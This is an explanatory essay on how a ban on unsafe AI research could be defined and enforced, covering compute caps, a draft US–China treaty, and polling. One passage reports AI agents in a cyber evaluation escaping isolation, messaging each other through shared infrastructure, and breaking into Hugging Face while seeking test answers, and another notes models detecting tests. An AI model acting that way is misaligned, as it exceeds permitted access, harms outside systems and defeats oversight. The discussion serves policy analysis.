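# Defining and Verifying Unsafe AI Research for Prohibition

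## What would a ban on unsafe AI research forbid, and why is one proposed?

A ban on unsafe AI research would forbid work on artificial intelligence that supporters of the ban think could lead to systems nobody can control. They chiefly fear superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest proposal so far, a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Bills in the US Congress followed in 2026.

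### Training, inference and compute

Developers make a modern AI system by training it. They run data through a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and an automatic procedure changes the weights until the results improve. Nobody writes the system's behaviour line by line or can reliably work it out from the weights afterwards, which is a large part of why it is uncertain whether such systems can be controlled. The trained system is called a model, and running it to answer a question or write a program is called inference.

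Both activities use compute, the amount of calculation a job takes. Training compute is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and the totals are so large that people write them in powers of ten, such as 10^24, which is a one followed by 24 zeros. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty says that GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and that about 30 models had passed that mark by 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year.

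Much of the policy argument follows from the fact that training an AI model takes far more hardware than running it (inference). In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) takes perhaps 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. The trained model can then run on only a few.

Developers can make a model more capable by using more compute or by using compute better, which is usually called algorithmic progress. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such trends, gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which does substantially better than the much older GPT-3 on a standard test of knowledge even though both took the same amount of training compute. Much of the gain may come from cleaner and better-chosen data, so "algorithmic" is a loose term.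 Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, while safety research aims to make them more controllable, understandable or harmless.

### Two senses of "unsafe"

Research can be unsafe because of what it produces. A new training method does no harm on its own, but someone could later use it to build a dangerous system. Barnett defines dangerous outputs broadly, including models that could do catastrophic harm themselves, models that could substantially help to develop such a model, and models that somebody could modify to do either.

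Research can also be unsafe while it is being done, regardless of how its results are used. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the clearest example so far, from July 2026, which the company called a "warning shot". OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It intended to isolate the tests from the internet, and it used weaker safeguards than on its public products because it wanted to learn what the models could do. The AI agents in the test (models working through long tasks on their own) got around the isolation, passed messages to one another through shared infrastructure, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. Many were looking for answers to the test. They also broke into part of OpenAI's own research network. No human had directed any of this.

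Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 and that staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing. Some experts resist the more dramatic descriptions. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that the agent had "not gone rogue" but had cheated on a task OpenAI gave it. That is a fair point about motive, but it makes little difference to Hugging Face, whose servers the agents still entered.

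The incident is an awkward case for anyone drafting a ban. The model that did most of the damage was for internal research only, so a ban on releasing dangerous models would not have covered it. The work was a test of dangerous abilities, meant to help OpenAI choose its safeguards, so a ban that exempted safety research might well have allowed it. This kind of danger calls for rules about how to run an experiment, such as better isolation, closer monitoring, and giving someone the authority to stop it. OpenAI says it has tightened its practice along those lines. Although the proposed bans deal mostly with dangerous products, the incident has become an argument for them. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* notes that Senator Sanders referred to it when announcing a bill to ban superintelligence.

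### Deployment, possession, training, research

A law against dangerous AI systems could apply at several points. It could forbid companies to deploy such a system, meaning to use it or sell access to it, or forbid anyone to possess one. It could also forbid the training run that produces the system, or research into making such training runs cheaper or more effective.

Advocates have pushed for bans that apply early in this sequence, for practical reasons. A model's weights are a file, which Barnett puts at around one terabyte for the top open models. He argues that a state could delete every copy of a dangerous model and still be unable to prove it to a rival. Policing the model's use would mean monitoring even small clusters of chips. A frontier training run takes thousands of expensive chips, which come from a handful of factories, so training is probably the easiest stage for governments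 to stop.

The draft treaty has separate articles on developing or deploying superintelligence, on training, and on research. A limit on large training runs restricts only the few organisations that can afford one, while a ban on research restricts a professor who could otherwise invent a better method and publish it.

### Why a cap on compute is thought to leak

The simplest rule would limit how much compute, measured in FLOP, a training run can use. The draft treaty sets this cap at 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. But as methods improve, developers could train more capable models without exceeding a fixed cap.

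Suppose that the law caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP and that methods improve threefold a year. A level of capability that takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP when the cap comes into force takes about 2.7 × 10^25 after one year, 9 × 10^24 after two, 3 × 10^24 after three and 10^24 after four. A developer can then legally reach, under the same cap, a capability that would have required eighty times as much compute at the start.

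Is threefold the right figure? It is close to a well-known older one. In 2024 Ho and colleagues compared 231 language models and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved roughly every 8 months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months, as Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* describes. The newest estimate is a little lower. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four earlier measurements and arrives at about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. Half the weight in that pool goes to a measurement of inference, so it is an imperfect guide to training. Others go much higher. Epoch AI in early 2026 offered a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has its upper figure in the title. Small differences in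 the yearly rate compound into enormous ones:

| Estimate | Gain per year | What a 10^24 cap allows after four years, in FLOP at the starting methods |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, pooled | 2.5-fold | 4 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8-fold | 6 × 10^25 |
| Round figure in the example | 3-fold | 8 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 10^28 |
| MIRI, upper estimate | 60-fold | 10^31 |

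These calculations assume that algorithms would keep improving at the old rate under the cap, but there is a reasonable argument that they would not. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed key innovations one by one and measured what each had contributed. Earlier work had estimated a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, but they could account for less than a hundredfold in small training runs. Much of the remainder seems to come from a few changes that help more in larger runs. If so, part of the apparent algorithmic progress depended on growth in compute and would stop under a cap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which capabilities stagnate once compute stops growing. Tadepalli uses related work by Gundlach's group to derive a gain of about 2.6-fold over those eleven years that does not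 depend on scale, or 9% a year. At that rate, after four years under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the largest permitted run would be equivalent to only 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP with the original algorithms.

It would be rash to rely on this. The experiments used runs of at most 10^18 FLOP, so the conclusions about 10^23 FLOP extrapolate across five orders of magnitude, as Epoch AI points out. Models also improved over the year before Epoch wrote without much growth in training compute. And researchers who could no longer scale up would have good reason to look for methods that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The leak is probably several-fold a year, though nobody has measured it under a cap.

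The draft treaty lets governments lower the cap as training methods improve, but this would work only for a while. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the cap would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP after four years to keep capability from rising. That is close to the level below which the treaty requires no monitoring. Barnett argues that one consumer graphics chip might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, and inspectors could not monitor every such chip.

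Developers might also get around compute limits by spreading one training run over many small clusters, each within the rules. They can let a finished model run for longer before answering, which improves its answers without further training. They can also train a small model on a large one's outputs, which is called distillation. In an early example cited by Epoch AI, the small model kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute.

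Advocates worry most that AI systems could take over AI research, with each generation designing a better one. Tadepalli models this with the number of chips and human researchers held fixed, and finds that progress feeds on itself and accelerates in 49% of simulations, but warns against reading that figure as a probability. The model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so it cannot show whether a cap on training would stop the process.

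For these reasons, a proposal that starts with controls on chips also extends to research. Barnett thinks that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. *Why a research ban?*, a page that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that a single 2017 paper made it practical to train useful language models on specialised commercial chips. It warns that another paper could do the same for ordinary chips. The page also acknowledges that no law can stop scientists from thinking.

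### From a pause to a draft treaty

The proposals have grown broader and longer-lasting since 2023. In March of that year, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The letter, which has about 32,000 signatures, proposed a pause in training, "not a pause on AI development in general", and called for research to continue but shift towards making existing systems safer and more accurate.

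The same institute released the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed it, though they interpret it differently. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, took it as a call for superintelligence research to stop. Another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The statement is compatible with both readings. It sets the conditions for lifting a prohibition but does not specify which activities count as development.

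A month later, Scher and colleagues offered their draft treaty as an example of how such a prohibition could work in practice. The treaty would explicitly restrict research as well as training, and its halt might last decades, rather than the six months proposed in 2023.

### The case for a ban and the case against

The case for a ban rests on the risk of irreversible harm. Scher and colleagues hold that developers are not on course to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what people intend, before somebody builds superintelligence, and that a misaligned superintelligence could permanently disempower humanity. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. They also point out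 that societies take strict precautions against far smaller risks, such as those of nuclear power. The concern has spread beyond AI researchers, and a former British defence secretary makes a similar plea in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up beneficial capabilities and the American lead, impose costs on industry, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and open some paths to authoritarian abuse.

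Opponents think it would be absurd to give up the benefits of more capable AI. In September 2026, Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, responded to the Sanders bill in a statement. He argued that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families, and that China "will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does". He also argued that the benefits are already tangible while many of the gravest risks "remain speculative", so safety work should go on alongside development. An earlier article, *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (Castro, 2025), argued that a ban would also break with an American tradition of protecting the freedom to think and innovate.

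The objection about China is strong against a ban in one country, and the treaty's drafters agree with it. They estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months. The objection is weaker against a treaty that also binds China, which would depend on whether each side could check on the other. The draft treaty would leave today's models in use, so the lost benefits would be those of better models, and these are also a prediction about what AI might become. On the objection that the danger is speculative, Castro wrote in 2025 that AI systems were "powerful tools, not autonomous threats". The claim that they are not autonomous threats is hard to maintain after the Hugging Face break-in, though that was the work of agents cheating on a test and was far less serious than human extinction.

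Two computer scientists at Princeton make a deeper criticism. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the idea that AI is like a separate species. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which they count as "normal" technologies even though both transformed societies. Narayanan's slides of the same title emphasise the stages between a new method and its effects on the world, from invention to products to the gradual adaptation of people and organisations. On this view, there may be no single moment of danger for a ban to prevent. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, argues that even if superintelligence does one day pose an existential risk, whatever lawmakers do now to prepare for it will prove to have been aimed at the wrong thing. This argument does not apply to laws against present harms. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*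 objects more bluntly that "You can't ban something that doesn't exist."

Advocates reply that waiting until it exists is the one approach they are sure would fail, because a trained model is easy to copy and its deletion is hard to prove. The two camps disagree about the pace of AI, but the most important disagreement for a ban is whether a society that waits for clearer evidence could still act on it. Narayanan and Kapoor's gradualist view implies that it could. Barnett thinks that nobody may be able to tell when the last chance to act has passed, and wants governments to prepare the means of restraint now, even if they never use them.

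## Does the public want such a ban?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and about two-thirds support a pause or a ban on superintelligence when asked about one. Far fewer choose to stop when slowing down is also an option. Pollsters have hardly ever asked about banning research, the part of the proposals that would restrict scientists most directly, so there is little evidence of what the public thinks about it.

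### The pace of AI

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and roughly a quarter thought the pace was about right. 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought it was developing too quickly.

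Other pollsters get similar answers. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 63% said "too quickly", 2% said "too slowly" and 16% were unsure. YouGov (2026) found at the start of June that majorities of Democrats (71%), independents (59%) and Republicans (66%) said "too quickly".

Opinion of AI seems to have become more negative since 2023. That year the Sentience Institute, a non-profit that studies attitudes to AI and other minds, found in its AIMS survey that 49% of respondents thought AI development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine and 2.5% thought it was too slow (*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*). Survey questions differ too much to show a precise trend. A better measure comes from Pew, which has asked since 2021 whether people feel more concerned or more excited about the growing use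 of AI. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, notes that the concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in June 2026 (52% to 9%), though Pew changed its introduction to the question in between.

Roser compared five American surveys from 2026 that recruited people at random, and found more negative than positive views in every one. Roser left out opt-in panels, which anybody can join, because their results can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew asked a random sample the same question, only 3% did. YouGov's panel is also opt-in, but its results on the pace of AI are close to those of AP-NORC and Pew, so the sampling problem probably matters little for that question.

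### A pause

In the summer of 2025 the survey firm Verasight asked 1,509 adults about "a temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks". The pause would last until stronger regulations were in place. Its report, *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, found 67% in favour, 16% against and 17% unsure.

Quinnipiac University released a national poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face break-in. It gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do, and 30% chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", while 47% chose to slow down. In a CBS News poll from the same month, *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans also wanted to slow development but not stop it.

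These results are compatible, because someone who would most like a slowdown may still prefer a pause to no restriction. A yes-or-no question measures whether people would accept a policy, which may not be the one they would choose from several options. The comparison is rough, since the Verasight and Quinnipiac polls were a year apart and described the AI systems differently, but a drop from 67% to 30% is too large to ignore. Even the option that 30% chose was a conditional stop.

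### A ban on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, commissioned the most detailed survey on this question. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) distinguishes "expert-level" AI, which performs as well as skilled human experts across many tasks, from "superhuman" AI, which it defines much as others define superintelligence.

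Thirty percent said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Only 16% wanted development to go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Advocates can therefore cite 30% support for a permanent ban and 64% for a ban that ends when certain conditions are met, which is roughly what the Statement on Superintelligence demands.

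In September 2026, 68% of likely voters polled supported a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had just announced, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). The bill would "permanently ban" superintelligent AI and temporarily pause advanced AI development until a regulator had set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, surveyed more than 1,300 people for the poll.

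Opinion may have changed in the intervening year, especially after the Hugging Face incident. The bill also combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause, so someone who wanted only the pause could reasonably have answered yes to a question about the whole package. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes another poll, in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. That poll doesn't show whether voters would also oppose a government laboratory doing the same work.

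### A ban on research

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an American non-profit that advocates a more cautious approach to AI, asked voters about an emergency government capacity to shut down the riskiest AI research if necessary. In the poll, taken before the European Union passed its AI Act, 64% supported the idea and 16% opposed it (*Voters Support Bringing EU-Style AI Regulations to the US*).

This does not show that the public supports a research ban, because the question was about a power to use in an emergency, and it is hard to object to shutting something down once somebody has decided that it is necessary. Respondents could also have taken "research" to mean very different things, from a company's secret training run to a doctoral thesis.

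None of these pollsters asked whether the law should forbid AI systems from designing better AI systems (recursive self-improvement). The closest evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute's poll, in which 59% considered the prospect of systems improving without human permission a good reason not to develop expert-level AI. The pollsters also did not ask whether a university researcher should be free to publish a cheaper way to train a model. A person could easily oppose superintelligence but think the government should not restrict such a paper.

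### How the wording changes the answer

The benefits of AI are popular too. The Future of Life Institute's poll asked whether various outcomes were good reasons to develop advanced AI or good reasons not to:

| Outcome | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Good reason to develop** | | |
| Curing diseases (for superhuman AI: ending disease, ageing and death) | 83% | 58% |
| Competing with other countries | 60% | 59% |
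| **Good reason not to develop** | | |
| Mass unemployment | 61% | not listed |
| Systems becoming impossible to control | not listed | 66% |
| Potential extinction of humanity | not listed | 66% |

More people accepted curing diseases as a reason to develop expert-level AI than accepted extinction as a reason not to develop superhuman AI. Campaigns for and against a ban could both quote this survey accurately. Respondents judged each reason separately, so the results don't show how people would vote if they had to give up the cures to avoid the risk.

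Verasight's January 2024 question came closer to a real trade-off by giving arguments both for speeding AI up (better lives and richer economies) and for slowing it down (safety). Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* reports 47% for slowing down, 24% for speeding up and 29% for neither. AIPI had reported 72% for slowing down and 8% for speeding up in 2023. Different samples and answer scales may explain some of the gap, but hearing the case for AI probably reduces the majority for restraint. Slogans have the opposite effect, since few people favour getting AI wrong. AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) reports that 77% of the 2,123 adults in a 2025 Axios Harris poll wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time".

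Competition with China affects public support for a ban less than one might expect, at least in the way pollsters have asked about it. In a June 2024 AIPI poll reported by TIME, 50% said the United States should use its lead to prevent any country from building powerful AI, while 23% said it should build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. But the first option assumes that the United States can stop every other country. The question did not cover the case that worries opponents of a ban, in which the United States stops and China continues.

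Survey researchers also worry about agreement bias, the tendency of some people to agree with any statement a pollster reads out. It is likely to be worse on subjects people have not thought much about. The usual way to measure it is to give half the sample a statement and the other half its opposite. If majorities agree with both, many people are simply agreeing. None of the AI polls here used that design, though several contain signs of the problem. In a March 2026 Ipsos survey included in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76% that people need to keep up with it. At least 42% must have agreed with both, although the two views are compatible, if in some tension.

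In the Future of Life Institute's poll, nearly three-quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove safety. So more than a third must have supported both continuing development and pausing it. They may have meant that either would be better than the present situation, which is sensible but not a firm preference for a ban.

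Agreement bias cannot fully explain these results, however. Quinnipiac offered respondents four options rather than a statement to agree with, and 77% still chose to stop or slow down. Support for a slower pace looks solid, but the majorities for particular measures are less secure.

### How much people care

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), published in the magazine The Argument, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026. In the poll, 27% said that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two issues, while about 2% thought it was likely and included AI.

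Pollsters call this low salience, meaning that people hold an opinion but it does not much affect their vote. It may also mean that some of them do not quite believe what they told the pollster. Quinnipiac's much-quoted figure of 73% concerned about human survival also needs careful reading. The question was "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", and almost half of the 73% were only "somewhat" concerned. People can be somewhat concerned that this could potentially happen without expecting it to.

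Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that likely Democratic presidential candidates avoided the question of a pause on AI, while midterm candidates in both parties were quicker to endorse a pause on data centres. A Fox News poll had found that 70% of voters opposed an AI data centre in their own community. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, told Axios that the Democrats were being "overly cautious" and making a strategic error. He may be right, but opposition to a local data centre is weak evidence of support for limits on research.

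The issue may also be becoming more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in a recent poll. Support that looks broad in a survey could narrow once a bill has a well-known sponsor.

### Other countries

Attitudes abroad matter because the draft treaty would have to bind other countries, above all China. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Gallup has called a similar pattern the "Paradox of the Worried West." *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) explains that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future. Familiarity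 with AI therefore does not seem to be enough to reassure people. American support for a pause is a poor guide to what voters elsewhere would accept, and in China public opinion would have a less direct effect on whether the government signed.

### People who work on AI

Ignorance alone does not explain the public's worries. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI systems could already do. Among those with high scores, 79% considered possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those with low scores. People who described themselves as advanced or expert, or who worked in technology, were less worried, like the low scorers.

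Respondents who worked in AI or machine learning were the group most likely to support unrestricted development, at 52%, but their most popular option was heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both. These workers make up a small part of a general sample, and few of them are likely to work at the laboratories a ban would affect most.

Researchers' fears are easier to document than their views on a ban. The 2023 survey that the treaty's drafters cite was about risk, and a researcher who fears an extremely bad outcome might favour a ban, more safety research or neither.

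More than 1,100 employees of AI companies made a more specific request in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools would help enforce a ban, but requesting them is not the same as requesting a ban. The signatories were also self-selected, so their number does not show what a typical employee thinks. By September, even the leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

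### What a legislator can infer

A legislator can be fairly confident that voters would accept slower progress in return for safety rules. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% against. Gallup found that 80% would keep government rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% would reduce them to speed up development (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Both majorities are larger than any for a pause or a ban.

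The polls give weaker evidence that a ban would address what worries voters. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten adults considered it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, but nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. A ban modelled on the draft treaty would leave today's models in use, so much of the threat to jobs and many of the opportunities for misuse would remain.

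Under a conditional ban, somebody would have to decide when the conditions had been met, and voters do not want the companies to do it. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74% said they had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Voters have little faith in politicians either, and Labow reports that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's poll preferred international scientific organisations and national regulators. That gives a legislator some support for expert review of dangerous projects, but the experts would still have to decide which research to forbid, and no poll has asked the public what that should include.

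## Where could the line between permitted and forbidden research be drawn?

Researchers can obey a ban only if they can tell what it forbids, so a good definition should let them judge a project before starting it. It should also let an inspector observe whether the project complies, cover little harmless work, be hard to game, and still make sense after several years of technical change. These criteria can conflict. For example, a numerical threshold gives much clearer guidance than vague wording but becomes outdated much sooner.

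Lawmakers could define forbidden work by its outcome (superintelligence), by what the resulting system can do, by the compute used to train it, by the subject of the research, by the researcher's purpose, or by the conditions under which people do the work. None of these lines fully passes all five tests:

| Line drawn by | Researcher can apply it beforehand | Inspector can observe it | Catches little harmless work | Hard to game | Ages well |
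|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Capabilities | No | Partly, after training | Mostly | Partly | Yes |
| Training compute | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Subject | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Purpose | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Working conditions | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Partly |

### Outcomes and capabilities

The most direct rule would forbid creating superintelligence. Article I of the draft treaty does this, and Article II defines superintelligence as AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The rule would permit nearly all harmless work, and it would not go out of date, because it mentions no particular technology. But nobody could apply it, because a researcher cannot calculate whether a planned system would have this ability, and an inspector could not safely test for it.

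In their introduction, Scher and colleagues give a second definition of superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A system might meet one definition and not the other, for example if it could design a lethal pandemic but remained poor at much else. The American bills of 2026 have their own definitions. The treaty's drafters get round the problem by presuming that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to create superintelligence. The practical provisions are in other articles.

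A line based on capability would forbid systems that can do particular dangerous things, such as carrying out AI research without human help. The drafters would prefer this to a limit on compute, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict a new system's abilities before training it. By the time a test reveals a dangerous ability, it may be too late to contain the system.

The tests are also unreliable. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the science of evaluating AI capabilities as "nascent" and notes that unexpected abilities are often discovered only after a system is in use. A poor result does not prove that a model lacks an ability, since testers may have failed to draw it out. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, adds that nobody can currently put an upper bound on what a model can do, and that models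 increasingly detect when they are being tested.

To make a capability line more workable, Scher suggests that a treaty could limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. A developer can measure the share of code before training. A major drawback is that the rule would also prevent companies from training better coding assistants, which are among the most useful AI products.

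### Training compute

The draft treaty relies most heavily on compute. Article IV prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total compute, and then get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The run may use only methods on the treaty's whitelist. Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.

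A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training (further training of a finished model), including post-training of models from before the treaty. Governments could not recall the many large models whose weights are already public, but they could try to stop people from improving them substantially. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for work such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

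A developer can estimate the compute for an ordinary training run with a short formula:

**training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Running the model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

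| Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^21 | No permission needed |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | Monitored |
| 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | Monitored |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Prohibited |

The largest legal model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have about 11 billion parameters. A developer could still train a 70-billion-parameter model by using far fewer tokens, but it would be weaker.

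An inspector can check the estimate against the hardware. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) on the European Union's AI Act include both methods, one based on the model's architecture and one on the chips. In the chip-based method, an inspector multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran, allowing for idle capacity. The treaty lets people keep up to 16 H100 chips without monitoring. Its drafters calculate that a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the upper threshold of 10^24.

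The treaty's monitored range would include a lot of small-scale work. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission's experts examined eight reference models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. Training them took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so the developers of all eight would have needed approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers a threshold of 10^24 FLOP the most cautious option but warns of unnecessary burdens. The treaty's monitoring starts at a hundredth of that threshold.

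#### What the formula misses

The formula suits pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. It works less well for reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and training favours the attempts that score well. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) counts the compute for reinforcement learning as 2 × parameters × tokens generated, plus 6 × parameters × tokens used to update the model.

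Suppose a developer takes an existing model with 8 billion parameters, generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts and updates the model on 1 trillion of them. The updates take 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, about half the treaty's limit for post-training. Generating the attempts takes another 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which brings the total to about twice the limit. The run is therefore legal only if generation doesn't count toward the limit.

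Generating answers can take up most of the training time. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) describes training a small model to suggest ideas to a separate model that writes the answers. In a typical training step of 413 seconds, writing and judging answers took roughly 94% of the time, while updating the small model took about 10 seconds. The draft treaty includes reinforcement learning in its definition of training, but leaves unclear whether to count the work of separate models that write or grade answers but are not themselves updated.

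The draft treaty also has gaps in how it counts the compute behind a model. Its limits apply to each run, and it does not specify whether compute from several runs on the same model is counted together. Inspectors would notice a series of large runs, because each would need approval, but the ceiling alone would not forbid it. The European guidelines count the original model's compute towards a distilled version, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The draft treaty has no such rule, though it could easily adopt one.

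Heavy inference is harder to deal with. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, a third of the compute needed to train on that token. A model that has generated three times as many tokens as it was trained on has therefore used as much compute in operation as in training, and none of that operating compute counts towards the cap. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that none of the main existing compute rules addresses inference. In its illustrative example, a capability takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it reasons at length or makes many attempts. A gap of that size would bring a system from far above the treaty's ceiling down to it.

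Inference weakens a cap on training but does not make the cap useless. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found clear saturation points beyond which extra reasoning brought little benefit. Barnett adds that dangerous amounts of inference might be feasible only on clusters large enough to be monitored already.

#### Choosing the number

The treaty's ceiling is far lower than the thresholds the EU and US have set. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10^26. Those rules imposed extra duties above their thresholds, whereas the treaty would prohibit any training above its ceiling.

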